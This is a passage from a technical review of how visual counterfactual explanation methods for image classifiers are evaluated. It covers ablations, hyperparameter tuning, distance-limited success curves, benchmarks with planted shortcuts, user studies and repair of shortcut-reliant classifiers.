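The first ablation removed DVCE's robust classifier, which filters the gradients. The second computed gradients on the noisy images instead of the one-step clean estimate. A third comparison replaced the most closely related target class, such as leopard for cheetah, with the other ten. All figures are percentages, and the committee columns show averages over the committee's trained members.

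| Classifier | Flip rate: full method | No robust filter | Noisy gradients | Other targets | Committee: full method | No robust filter | Other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 68 | 71 | 71 | 48 |
| UNet | 99 | 95 | 99 | 90 | 49 | 21 | 20 |
| AlexNet | 99 | 98 | 91 | 96 | 38 | 7 | 21 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 83 | 37 | 72 | 40 | 8 | 16 |
| Swin | 90 | 71 | 35 | 55 | 45 | 12 | 19 |
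| SimCLR | 45 | 57 | 0 | 53 | 13 | 2 | 5 |

Removing the robust filter barely changed AlexNet's flip rate but cut the committee's from 38% to 7%. Measured by validity alone, the filter would have seemed almost useless.

The importance of a setting also depends on the classifier. Noisy gradients did not harm the robust ResNet-50 or the UNet, which had both been trained on noisy images, but they cut ConvNeXt's flip rate by 58 points. AlexNet lost only 8 points, although it had no such training. Väth and colleagues suggest that a small network is less sensitive to noise because it learns only a few features. A comparison on one classifier could have found that the clean estimate matters or that it doesn't, depending on the classifier chosen.

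SimCLR, which learned its features without labels, behaved differently from the other models. Its flip rate rose without the filter, and with the full method the rate varied widely between source classes, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Väth and colleagues think its gradients may often conflict with those of the robust classifier, in which case the filter would produce a compromise direction that helps neither model.

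However, oracle accuracy would be a poor basis for deciding whether to keep the filter. The control run with the random network showed that the filter adds recognisable features of its own, and choosing settings by this measure would favour those features whether or not the classifier uses them. As a simple safeguard, Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that the classifier under study does not assign to the target class. This would have removed all the random network's images, but the images that remain for other classifiers could still contain features added by the filter.

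### Choosing the size of the edit

The same group later examined the weight between validity and closeness. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, define a counterfactual by three conditions: its distance from the factual image is at most δ, the classifier prefers the target class to every other class, and its probability under the distribution of real images is at least ε. An adversarial example meets the first two conditions but falls below ε. Nobody knows the true distribution, so they draw images from a diffusion model and look for the one that maximises

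λ · p(y′ | x′) − d(x, x′)

where p is the classifier's probability for the target class. Here λ multiplies the classifier's term, so raising it allows larger edits. Their search starts from pure noise instead of a partly noised photograph, which leaves the distance term to keep the result close to the original.

In one example they added glasses to a face with four values of λ:

| λ | L1 distance per pixel value | Confidence in "glasses" | Extra bits per pixel value |
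|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 96.2% | −0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 98.9% | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 99.9% | −0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 99.7% | −0.56 |

The last column measures realism by comparing how many bits the diffusion model would need to encode the counterfactual and the factual image. A negative value means the counterfactual needs fewer bits. Unlike FID, this measure works for single images. In a separate test on CelebA, adversarial examples needed 1.1 more bits per pixel value than their originals.

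All four edits changed the decision, so the flip rate would not distinguish them, although the glasses were hardest to recognise at λ = 0.1. These edits are all of one face, and the trend is not perfectly regular. Vaeth and colleagues suggest showing a user several such images with their scores and letting the user choose. Removing a term altogether had a much larger effect. The average distance on CelebA rose from 0.6 to 4.7 without the distance term, and average confidence in the target class fell from 99.5% to 49.9% without the classifier's term.

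DiDAE has no such weight, but it still needs a rule for how far to move along a direction. A fixed rule replaces the coefficient c with

c′ = (1 − l) · c

so l = 1 removes the feature and l = 2 reverses it. Suppose the coefficients in the data run from −3 to 3. With l = 5, an image at 0.2 moves to −0.8, which may be too little to see, while an image at 2 moves to −8, far outside the data. Bender and colleagues therefore move each coefficient to the smallest or largest value found in the validation images.

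In a 2026 ablation on blond hair, fixed values of the step size l up to 1 barely changed the faces, and values of 5 or more produced unrealistic ones. A step size derived from the data avoided both problems. The evidence is a set of example images, decoded with the less accurate of DiDAE's two inversion methods. These results do not rule out that a well-chosen fixed value between 1 and 5 would also work.

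The number of validation images is also a hidden setting of the rule. If a coefficient follows a normal distribution, the largest of 100 values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. A larger validation set would therefore produce stronger edits from the same model. A fixed percentile, such as the 99th, would be more stable.

### A procedure for tuning

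A fair comparison needs a rule for choosing settings that works the same way for every method. One possible procedure is:

1. Fix a validity floor before looking at any results, for example that 90% of all attempts must flip the classifier under study. A stricter floor would also require a second classifier to repeat the flips.
2. Set aside validation images for tuning and keep the images for the final report unseen.
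3. Run each method on the validation images with a range of settings, allowing the same number of trials or the same computing time for each.
4. Discard every setting below the floor. Among the rest, choose the one with the best score on a latent-space metric, such as distance or sparsity.
5. Freeze the settings, run each method on the unseen images with several random seeds, and compute the reported scores with a different encoder.

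Suppose guidance strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give flip rates of 60, 85, 93 and 99%, with average latent distances of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 2.1. Only strengths of 4 and 8 meet the floor, and minimizing distance then gives 4. Without a floor, minimizing distance would give 1, or 0 if that were an option, and a strength of 0 would return every image unchanged.

The guidance scale for DiffSCM, a causal image generator, was selected using CLD. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* found that this choice substantially limited how often the images showed the requested change. Higher scales, together with training for 500,000 steps instead of 30,000, improved the results considerably but preserved less of the original image. Because the training also changed, the improvement can't be attributed to the guidance scale alone.

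Published work supports several parts of the procedure. The sweeps above show why validity has to constrain the choice, and *DocVCE* chose its starting step similarly, giving up some closeness to avoid losing flips. *Causal-Adapter* ran its sweep on validation images. Changing the encoder is meant to address the bias that Bender and colleagues acknowledge in DiDAE's scores on faces. But the procedure as a whole is inferred from these results and is not an established protocol. The 90% floor, the equal budgets and the switch of encoder after tuning are proposals that still need testing.

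If the latent metric in step 4 is averaged over successful edits only, each setting is scored on different images, so the fairest average uses the images that every surviving setting flips. The metric also has to fit the purpose. Latent distance favours the nearest counterfactual, so a developer looking for shortcuts would do better with sparsity, and with a diversity score if the method returns several edits. If no setting of a method reaches the floor, the evaluator should report that rather than lower the floor for that method.

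### Why tuning inflates the reported score

Suppose a method has a true flip rate of 90% at each of 20 settings. Measured on 100 images, the rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the 20 measurements are independent, the highest will average about 95.6%. A paper that reports this figure overstates the flip rate by almost 6 points, and the apparent gain will disappear on new images. The settings are normally tested on the same images, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of settings tried.

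New images correct this kind of error but not a fault in the metric. If an encoder doesn't capture the background, tuning for the shortest latent distance will favour settings that darken it, and those edits will score just as well on unseen images. A second encoder that captures the background would detect the darkening, which is why step 5 changes both the images and the encoder. The two encoders should also be trained on different data or labels, or they may miss the same features.

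A comparison can be unfair even when the baseline runs at its default settings, because developers choose defaults for a particular dataset, classifier and metric. DiME's default weights, for example, worked on CelebA but failed on most CelebA-HQ images until its developers strengthened the guidance. A competitor who kept the defaults would have reported a weak baseline and could still have claimed that the comparison was fair.

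Papers usually tune the new method but not its rivals. In the DiDAE benchmark, Bender and colleagues ran the rival explainers with their published defaults. They gave every method the same number of attempts and the same repair budget, and DiDAE has less to tune because its step comes from the data. But a default that suits faces may not suit artificial squares, so readers cannot tell from the published scores whether a method is weak or its settings were unsuitable.

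### Success under a distance limit

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* takes a different approach. Instead of requiring a flip rate and then looking for small edits, it sets a limit t on the distance and counts the edits that flip the decision within it:

success(x, x′, t) = 1 if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) < t, and 0 otherwise

Plotting the success rate for many values of t gives a curve for each method. Failed attempts count against a method at every value of t, so it cannot improve its score by succeeding only on easy images.

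The test covered 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative. It compared the paper's own method, which shifts pixel values towards those in a similar positive image, with GANterfactual and a diffusion autoencoder called MoPaDi. On the brain scans, the best version of the new method succeeded for 85% of images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. GANterfactual changed most decisions, but none of its images came within the largest L1 or L2 limit. On skin lesions, the new method led at small limits, with 67% success at an LPIPS of 0.48. At larger limits, GANterfactual, MoPaDi and a crude pasted patch overtook it, so a table with a single limit would not have shown the change in ranking.

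The largest limit in these plots is the 99th percentile of the distances between pairs of images in the dataset, so a scan of a randomly chosen other patient would nearly always count as close. Only the lower part of the curve tests whether a counterfactual still resembles its own factual image.

The criterion also doesn't measure realism, and an adversarial attack could reach nearly 100% at a very small limit, so a second classifier or a realism check would still be needed. The curves depend on settings too. Both generative rivals used default parameters, and nobody tuned them to make small edits. The new method enlarges its edit gradually, stops at the first flip and has a distance limit built into its search. Part of its lead may come from that stopping rule. To test this, one could tune each method on validation images separately for every limit and plot the best results on unseen images.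 That would combine the two approaches, with a distance limit in place of the validity floor.

Reporting several distances helps here. The new method searches with L2, but it also performed best under LPIPS, which it never optimised, when the distance limit was small.

### Every target class

A two-class task has only one possible target class for each image, but a ten-class task has nine, and researchers can choose the easy ones. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) tested every possible target with five methods on nine network architectures, six trained on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

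One of the five methods searches over pixels, as Wachter and colleagues' method does, and another is the prototype method. The other three search the latent space of a GAN. Min-Edit looks for any image with the target label, C-Min-Edit adds a distance penalty, and PIECE first replaces feature values that would be unusual in the target class.

The table's first column counts successes over all targets, and the second counts images for which at least one target succeeded. IM1 (lower is better) and Moran's index (higher is meant to be better) are averages over successful counterfactuals.

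| Method | MNIST: all targets | MNIST: at least one | IM1 | Moran's index | CIFAR-10: all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7% | 98.8% | 3.31 | 0.69 | 99.3% |
| Prototype method | 67.2% | 100.0% | 1.08 | 0.50 | 65.8% |
| Min-Edit | 61.7% | 97.6% | 3.46 | 0.70 | 98.5% |
| Pixel search | 60.6% | 76.6% | 1.60 | 0.68 | 91.7% |
| PIECE | 27.2% | 78.8% | 3.03 | 0.70 | 75.5% |

If each image needs only one successful target, PIECE looks slightly better than the pixel search, but over all targets it succeeds less than half as often. The prototype method scores perfectly by the easier, one-target standard, which suits its original design because it normally picks the nearest class itself. On CIFAR-10, every method reaches at least 99% by that standard, which hides almost all the differences between them.

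The success of PIECE on MNIST depended heavily on the pair of digits, and also on the direction of the change. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, a 9 into a 4 in 33%, and a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. When Kareem and colleagues left out searches that had run out of time, the success rate rose from 57% to 78% for 4 to 9 and from 9% to 17% for 7 to 6, so the time limit caused only some of the failures. They also blame bugs in the original code and unsuitable hyperparameters, since the loss in all three GAN methods sometimes kept rising.

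Software may have affected the ranking. The pixel search failed for almost every image on one of the six MNIST networks, but only after that network had been converted between file formats. Assuming it had no successes on that network, its success rate averaged about 73% on the other five, which might have put it first. The methods also run in two programming frameworks, so Kareem and colleagues trained most networks twice, and the accuracy of the two copies differed by up to 5.3 points.

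Moran's index measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values. For n pixels with values xᵢ and mean x̄, it is

I = (n/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j touch, including at a corner, and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. The index is near 1 for large smooth areas, near 0 for random noise and near −1 for a fine alternating pattern. In one example, a 7 had an index of 0.72. Turning it into a 3 with the GAN methods gave values from 0.69 to 0.73, while the prototype method left a checkerboard pattern in one corner and scored 0.45.

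On both datasets, the method with the best IM1 had the worst Moran's index. Moran's index can detect scattered pixels that an autoencoder score misses, but it is no better as a complete measure of realism. An unchanged copy of the factual image has the same index, and adding a faint adversarial pattern barely alters it. Brightening the whole image or increasing its contrast does not change the index as long as no pixel values are clipped.

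The realism scores generally agreed poorly. Kareem and colleagues compared IM1 with a score based on similarity to real images of the target class. The rank correlation was 0.01 on MNIST, over 22,877 counterfactuals, and −0.07 on CIFAR-10. The correlation between Moran's index and the similarity score was 0.26 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. Tuning a method to improve one of these scores could therefore easily make another worse.

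These results don't mean that every comparison needs every target. Väth and colleagues doubt that turning an animal into food or a landscape is useful, but they also call the usual practice of choosing targets by how closely the class names are related rather arbitrary. A sensible compromise is to choose targets that a user might plausibly ask about, fix them before running any method, and publish the success rate for each pair.

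### Repeated runs and retrained classifiers

Random seeds affect the noise in a diffusion search, the starting weights of the classifier and often the selection of images. Repeating a slow method takes a lot of computing time. Väth and colleagues wanted to rerun their searches with different seeds to measure diversity but lacked the computing power. Bender and colleagues ran DiDAE four times on each dataset, but DiME, ACE and SCE only once on faces and tissue slides, where each run took days.

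On the tissue slides, DiDAE's edits flipped the predictions of both the classifier and its surrogate for 58.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points over four runs. DiME reached 49.5% in a single run. The 8.8-point difference is smaller than one standard deviation of DiDAE's results, so it is weak evidence that DiDAE is better on this measure.

Changing a setting can affect results more or less than changing the seed, depending on the data. On faces, replacing DDIM inversion with stored noise raised DiDAE's diversity from 52.5% to 75.8%. Results with stored noise varied by only about 3 points between runs, so this difference is probably real. On the artificial squares, the same change raised diversity from 79.2% to 83.0%, but the standard deviation between runs was 38 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

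Each repetition also retrained the classifier, so the spread in results reflects both differences between classifiers and randomness in the search. Running each method several times on each of several classifiers would separate the two.

*Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models* (Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu, 2025) examined two other kinds of repetition: searching again after adding slight noise to the factual image, and testing existing counterfactuals on ten classifiers retrained from different starting weights. The methods were REVISE, C3LT and CounteRGAN, which trains a GAN to produce the difference between the factual image and the counterfactual. All the edits were meant to produce the digit 8, from a 1 in the two-class task and from a 0, 3, 4, 5 or 9 in the multiclass task.

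| Method | Two classes: valid | Valid after retraining | Multiclass: valid | Valid after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 95.4% |
| C3LT | 65% | 64.5% | 100% | 100% |
| CounteRGAN | 15% | 13.5% | 47% | 37% |

Sahatova and colleagues also report the invalidation rate, the share of counterfactuals that lose the target label after retraining. In the two-class task, it was 19.5% for REVISE and 1.5% for CounteRGAN. But these figures match shares of all attempts, and CounteRGAN produced few valid counterfactuals. Of the counterfactuals that were valid at first, CounteRGAN lost about 10%, about half the proportion that REVISE lost. In the multiclass task, CounteRGAN lost about 20% of its valid counterfactuals and REVISE lost less than 5%.

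They were surprised that the two-class task looked more fragile, despite its simpler decision boundary. The choice of digits may explain this. They chose the starting digits for the multiclass task because the network's features placed them closest to 8. The two-class task used 1, which was not among those digits, so it required a larger change. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the number of classes, which would require using the same pairs of digits in both tasks.

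As noise in the factual image increased from the lowest level to the highest, CounteRGAN's validity in the multiclass task fell from 43% to 36%, while REVISE and C3LT maintained theirs. But REVISE often returned a visibly different 8 for an almost identical input, because a small change at the start can alter the path of its search. Both images may be correct, since many edits can flip the same decision. Still, they could lead users who see only one of them to different conclusions.

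A counterfactual that loses validity after retraining is not necessarily faulty. If the first classifier relied on the background and the retrained one does not, a counterfactual that darkens the background should stop working. If a method always returned a typical 8, its counterfactuals would stay valid after almost any retraining but would explain little about any of the classifiers.

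## Tests with known factors, human judges and classifier repair

Settings, random seeds and the choice of encoder all change a method's scores, and no score directly measures whether an explanation is useful. Researchers therefore need other evidence, which they can get by building images whose factors they control, asking people, or trying to repair a classifier with the counterfactuals and measuring whether it improves.

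### Characters with known attributes

*Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier comparisons because their metrics did not reflect how useful an explanation is to a user and the usual datasets have incomplete labels. CelebA's 40 attributes don't fully describe a face, and some, such as "attractive", are matters of opinion.

Their benchmark uses black-and-white images of characters, each fully described by a set of attributes including font, rotation and scale. Some attributes are causal, meaning they determine the label, and others are only correlated with it. The code, released as the *Bex explainability benchmark*, offers four versions of the data, with 6 or 10 correlated attributes and a correlation level of 0.5 or 0.95.

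Velazquez and colleagues want a counterfactual to change the classifier's prediction in an unexpected way. Suppose the correct label depends on a character's size, but the classifier also responds to the font. Enlarging the character changes both the correct label and the prediction, so a developer learns nothing new. Changing only the font should not change the prediction, so if it does, the edit has exposed a fault. DiVE's developers had already called uninformative edits trivial, but they needed a separately trained face network to recognise them. When every attribute is known, the correct label after an edit is known too. *Towards Robustness in Computer-based Image Understanding* (Velázquez Dorta, 2023) therefore compares the classifier under study with an optimal classifier and reports trivial counterfactuals separately.

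The benchmark includes six methods. DiVE, xGEM and Latent-CF search a latent space by gradient descent, and StylEx edits individual coordinates of a StyleGAN. DiCE and Growing Spheres were designed for tabular data. A seventh entry, an oracle with perfect information about which attributes are causal and which are correlated, shows how well a method could do with that information.

Every method receives the same latent vectors, generator and classifier, and returns altered latent vectors. Differences in score therefore come from the search, not the image generator. But diffusion methods such as DiME and ACE edit a noisy image instead of a single latent vector, so they don't fit the benchmark without changes.

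### Square and other planted shortcuts

Bender and colleagues used Square, a simpler dataset, in 2025 and again in their 2026 work on DiDAE. Each image shows a small square on a plain background and has only four factors: the square's brightness, its horizontal position, its vertical position, and the background's brightness. The label indicates whether the square's brightness is above 0.5, and the confounder is whether the background's is.

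In the 2026 version, the background matches the label in 98% of the training images, so a classifier that used only the background would be right 98% of the time in training. It would be right half the time on the test set of 1,000 images, which is balanced so that the background doesn't predict the label. Networks tend to learn the background because it covers more pixels and never moves.

The large background also makes Square a test of the explanation methods. A method that penalises changes to many pixels will tend to edit the small square, even if the classifier mostly uses the background. FakeMNIST, with its ten label pixels, tests the opposite case of a very small cue. The dominant rate is the score for editing the feature that the classifier mostly follows. In 2025, it was 0% for DiME, 7% for FastDiME, 37% for ACE and 104% for SCE. Photographs would not have allowed such an exact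 measurement, because the position and brightness of every object in them are unknown.

Other datasets mix planted and natural features. Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of CelebA faces so that it correlated with smiling. The tag's location is known, but the faces are still complex. For the DiDAE study, they also made images that each contain about four three-digit numbers, drawn from a set of 1,000. The label depended on the number 128, and 713 was the confounder. When DiDAE ranked a dictionary of roughly 1,000 directions by how many verified flips each produced, these two numbers came first and second, and every other direction scored zero.

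A classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures of fireboats and lifeboats was already 99.6 to 100% accurate, which left nothing to repair. Bender and colleagues therefore planted a shortcut by keeping only training images of fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one, 1,406 in total. They did not change the validation and test images.

Success on such data only partly carries over to photographs. Square's developers chose its factors, so the evaluation includes everything that can change. Photographs have factors that nobody has listed, and a method may fail on those. Such data also usually contains only one shortcut, which is stronger than most natural ones.

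Square also suits some methods better than others. Its two brightness factors occupy separate regions, which helps SCE because SCE restores regions that the edit doesn't need. DiDAE benefits because its encoder for Square was trained to predict the four factors, so that each would correspond to a straight direction in the latent space. An encoder trained on photographs may not have such directions.

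Bender and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, that the variety of scenes in ImageNet classes could explain why fewer of DiDAE's edits survive decoding on that dataset. Images of squares, or of cropped faces, look broadly alike, so a straight step in the latent space leads from one plausible image to another. Two ImageNet classes contain many unlike scenes, so a step between them may cross a gap.

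### Asking people

In most user studies, people judge whether an edited image looks good. Those who rated DVCE's images, for instance, judged whether the images were realistic and whether the change was meaningful. Such ratings can reveal artefacts that FID does not detect, but not whether the explanation is faithful to the classifier.

*Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced StylEx, tests whether people can identify what an edit changes. Its example is a coordinate that dilates cats' pupils, which someone will understand after seeing a few before-and-after pairs. If the coordinate dilated the pupils in some images and shortened the ears in others, each image might still look fine, but the coordinate would have no clear meaning. The test covers a coordinate's effect across many images, so it can detect inconsistencies that ratings of single images would miss.

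In the user study for V-CECE, which edits one named object at a time, Spanos and colleagues show volunteers the original street scene followed by the sequence of edits. The volunteers mark the step at which they think the label should change and say whether the final image has noticeable artefacts. If people would move off after the car in front disappears, but the classifier changes its answer only four edits later, the classifier is either using different evidence from people or reacting to artefacts. The study compares human judgement with the classifier's, but doesn't test whether the volunteers understand the classifier.

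*GANterfactual* tests understanding by having 118 people predict a pneumonia classifier's decisions. The choice of test images strongly affects whether such a study can detect understanding. For example, a classifier for Square might use only the background. A participant who learned nothing from the counterfactuals and assumes that the classifier looks at the square would still predict its answer correctly on 98% of images drawn from the training distribution. A participant who understood the shortcut would score 100%, and the study would need a very large number of answers to detect the difference. On balanced images, the same two people would score 50% and 100%.

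*Making Heads or Tails* uses counterfactuals to teach people to tell bird species apart. Its method replaces regions of one bird with regions of others and requires both to show the same part, such as the head. This tests whether the counterfactuals are useful for learning about birds, rather than about the classifier. If a classifier relies on habitat, a counterfactual that replaces the habitat behind a bird might be the best explanation of the classifier but teach people little about the birds.

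Automatic metrics can't simply replace these tests. Bender and colleagues cite user studies in which heat maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the nearest training examples did. Automatic scores for the maps barely predicted how useful they were. It is largely unknown whether the scores for counterfactuals predict usefulness any better. Bender and colleagues list as future work a blinded human study of unselected counterfactuals from every method. In their ImageNet experiments, the paper's first author was the human judge who decided which directions were shortcuts.

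### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, would be a cheap substitute for volunteers. It could describe the difference between two images, look for artefacts or choose the clearer of two edits. In V-CECE (2025), Spanos and colleagues used several versions of Claude to classify street scenes, which gives some idea of how stable such judgements are. They asked for each label seven times and took the majority answer, since a model can give different answers about the same image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's label took more edits to change when its reasoning mode was on, although the model's weights were the same. A model that judges counterfactuals would probably be just as sensitive to its settings, so a study would have to report them and repeat each question.

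A model's descriptions can also be wrong. Bender and colleagues named the directions in DiDAE's dictionary with CLIP-Dissect, a tool that uses CLIP to match directions to words. For a classifier of freight and passenger cars, before-and-after pictures showed that the directions named "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the railway car, which is legitimate evidence for the class. A developer who relied on the names alone might have taken both for shortcuts.

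Even an accurate description doesn't solve the faithfulness problem, because the model has no more access to the classifier's internals than a person does. A more informative test would give the judge counterfactuals together with the classifier's answers, then have it predict the classifier's answers on new, balanced images. Researchers would still need to check a sample against people, since a model might detect differences that nobody can see.

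### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Repair is a test of use that can run without people. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) takes a classifier with a shortcut, called the student, and trains it further on some of its own counterfactuals. The version in the DiDAE study works as follows:

1. Choose a training image and a target class, and generate a counterfactual.
2. Discard it if the student had already misclassified the original, if the student's confidence in the target class isn't above 0.5, or if the image looks too unlike the data.
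3. Ask a teacher whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class.
4. If it did, discard the counterfactual. If it didn't, add it to the training set with the label of the original image.
5. After collecting enough images, train the student on the enlarged set.

For the hair classifier, an image with darker hair is a true counterfactual. The student's prediction should change, so there is nothing to correct. An image with a darker background and the same blond hair is a false counterfactual. It is added to the training set with the label "blond", which trains the student to ignore the background.

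The teacher can be a person, but in most of the experiments it is an oracle classifier trained on data without the shortcut. All of DiDAE's edits along one direction are meant to change the same thing, so the teacher can look at a collage of examples and label the whole direction at once. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals per direction, this takes 10 decisions instead of 3,000.

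The result of the repair is the Gain, the share of the remaining accuracy gap that it closes:

Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Accuracy here is measured on real images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In 2026, Bender and colleagues used average group accuracy, the mean over all combinations of class and confounder, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. A student that improves from 50% to 88.5% has a Gain of 77%, and one that improves from 96% to 97% has a Gain of 25%. A negative Gain means that the repair lowered the student's accuracy.

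### SCE's repair experiments

Bender and colleagues ran the repair with four methods in 2025. The tagged faces are the CelebA images with the copyright tag, and the tissue slides come from two hospitals, one of which supplied all the malignant samples. The table gives the Gain in per cent.

| Method | Tagged faces, ResNet-18 | Tagged faces, vision transformer | Square | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
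| ACE | 37.8 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| DiME | 3.0 | −0.4 | 9.3 | −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 8.3 | 0.2 | −3.3 | 16.3 |
| SCE | 69.6 | 30.9 | 93.4 | 22.0 |

SCE had the highest Gain in every setting, though its lead on tissue slides was small. Flip rate was a poor guide to how well a method repaired the classifier. On tagged faces with the ResNet-18, DiME flipped 88.5% of decisions and ACE only 34.0%, yet ACE repaired far more. The second-classifier check explains much of this difference, since another network repeated 55.9% of ACE's flips but only 12.4% of DiME's. With the vision transformer, DiME flipped 90.0% of decisions but left the student slightly worse.

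One of SCE's ablations on Square also supports the check. Without the diffusion model that keeps the search near real images, SCE still scored a respectable 88.8% for sparsity and 74.8% for diversity, but its Gain fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. Of the other three scores, only the non-adversarial rate, at 41.4%, was low enough to indicate a problem.

### The DiDAE benchmark

The 2026 benchmark added DiDAE and a plain diffusion autoencoder, which moves all images in the same direction for a given classifier. It covered Square, tissue slides, and a classifier of blond hair confounded with sex. NAFR is the share of all images for which the predictions of both the classifier and a second network flip. NA is the share of images flipped for the classifier that also flip for the second network. All values are percentages.

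| Dataset | Method | NAFR | NA | Diversity | Sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Plain diffusion autoencoder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Square | DiME | 8.0 | 32.7 | 0.7 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Square | ACE | 1.2 | 58.4 | 10.0 | 78.3 | 38.8 |
| Square | FastDiME | 6.9 | 41.1 | 0.9 | 87.7 | 66.3 |
| Square | SCE | 92.1 | 93.4 | 73.3 | 84.0 | 90.6 |
| Square | DiDAE | 81.9 | 84.3 | 66.1 | 75.5 | 77.0 |
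| Blond hair | Plain diffusion autoencoder | 53.6 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Blond hair | DiME | 19.5 | 19.9 | 25.0 | 47.4 | 16.0 |
| Blond hair | ACE | 25.0 | 32.7 | 20.1 | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Blond hair | FastDiME | 8.4 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 35.3 | 13.1 |
| Blond hair | SCE | 96.5 | 96.5 | 22.8 | 29.5 | 23.4 |
| Blond hair | DiDAE | 58.9 | 82.7 | 71.8 | 61.1 | 35.5 |
| Tissue slides | Plain diffusion autoencoder | 41.8 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 12.5 |
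| Tissue slides | DiME | 49.5 | 53.2 | 2.3 | 47.6 | −3.9 |
| Tissue slides | ACE | 19.0 | 33.6 | 1.1 | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| Tissue slides | FastDiME | 34.6 | 38.4 | 5.1 | 38.4 | 15.3 |
| Tissue slides | SCE | 43.0 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 22.2 |
| Tissue slides | DiDAE | 58.3 | 61.7 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 35.0 |

SCE repaired the classifier best on the Square dataset, and DiDAE did best on the other two. DiDAE's lead on blond hair is fairly convincing because its Gain varied by only 2.3 points over four runs, although SCE was run only once. On tissue slides, DiDAE's Gain varied by 10.0 points, so its 12.8-point lead over a single run of SCE could be due to chance.

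On blond hair, the plain autoencoder's edits can pass the second-classifier check and still be nearly useless for repair, because its single direction changes hair colour and apparent sex together. An oracle that judges by hair will therefore tend to classify such an edit as a true counterfactual and discard it. DiDAE can change apparent sex alone, and when that changes the student's prediction, the resulting image is what the repair needs.

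Bender and colleagues also compared DiDAE with repair methods that need the confounder to be labelled. On Square, the best of these reached a Gain of 56.2%, and GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group the classifier handles worst, reached 20.8%. DiDAE reached 80.1% with the cheaper teacher. On photographs of crocodiles and lizards, where the surroundings are the confounder, the best method using labels reached 10.7% and DiDAE reached 16.3%. Counterfactuals can therefore be useful for repair, but a Gain of 16.3% leaves most of the errors in place.

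### Eight per cent of flips and 69 per cent Gain

On Square, repair with DiME closed 69% of the gap, even though a second network confirmed flips for only 8% of the images. SCE had more than eleven times as many confirmed flips and closed 91%. For DiDAE, 82% of the images had confirmed flips, and repair closed 77% of the gap, just 8 points more than with DiME.

NAFR measures how often a user who submits an image will get a sound counterfactual, whereas repair needs only enough good images to teach the student a rule, and on Square the rule is simple. In the DiDAE study, every method had a budget of 800 training counterfactuals. If the 800 were counted before the checks, DiME would have contributed about 200 flips, of which the second network would confirm about 65. If only usable images were counted, a low flip rate would add time but not affect the Gain.

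ACE flipped about 2% of decisions on Square, and its Gain averaged 38.8% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 38.8 percentage points. Two runs near 78% and two at 0 would produce these figures. A few images may therefore have been enough to repair most of the damage in some runs, while in others ACE apparently found none that helped.

Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a few reasonable samples may bring a large improvement on simple datasets, and that diversity may not be needed. On such data, a high Gain shows that a method can find some useful counterfactuals, but not that its explanations are generally good.

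The size of the Gain also depends on the repair. In the 2025 paper, a second network confirmed flips for about 9% of Square images with DiME and 9% with FastDiME, close to the 8% and 7% in the 2026 paper. But the Gain rose from 9.3% to 69.1% for DiME and from −3.3% to 66.3% for FastDiME, while SCE's Gain hardly changed. Since the counterfactuals were about as successful in both papers by this measure, the difference probably comes from the classifiers, the amount of training data or the repair procedure. Gains from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

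DiDAE's Gain also depends on the teacher and the student. On blond hair, labelling whole directions instead of single images cut Gain from 32.7% to 20.9%. Replacing the ordinary student with a linear layer on top of the encoder that DiDAE edits raised Gain to 70.6%.

### Which metrics agree with repair

The benchmark allows a rough check of the metrics. For each dataset, one can rank the six methods by a metric and by Gain, then calculate the rank correlation between the two rankings.

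| Metric | Square | Blond hair | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAFR | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| NA | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Diversity | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Sparsity | 0.43 | 0.60 | −0.37 |

On Square, NAFR and Gain rank the methods in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between them. Agreement is much weaker on the other datasets. With only six methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one of the twelve correlations does. The plain autoencoder also inflates the correlations for Square, because it flipped no predictions and came last on every metric.

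The negative correlation for sparsity on tissue slides is mainly due to DiME, which had the sparsest edits and the only negative Gain. A sparse edit is useless for training if it changes the wrong factor or works only on the student. Overall, the figures are compatible with NAFR and diversity being moderately useful guides, but also with neither being much use on real images.

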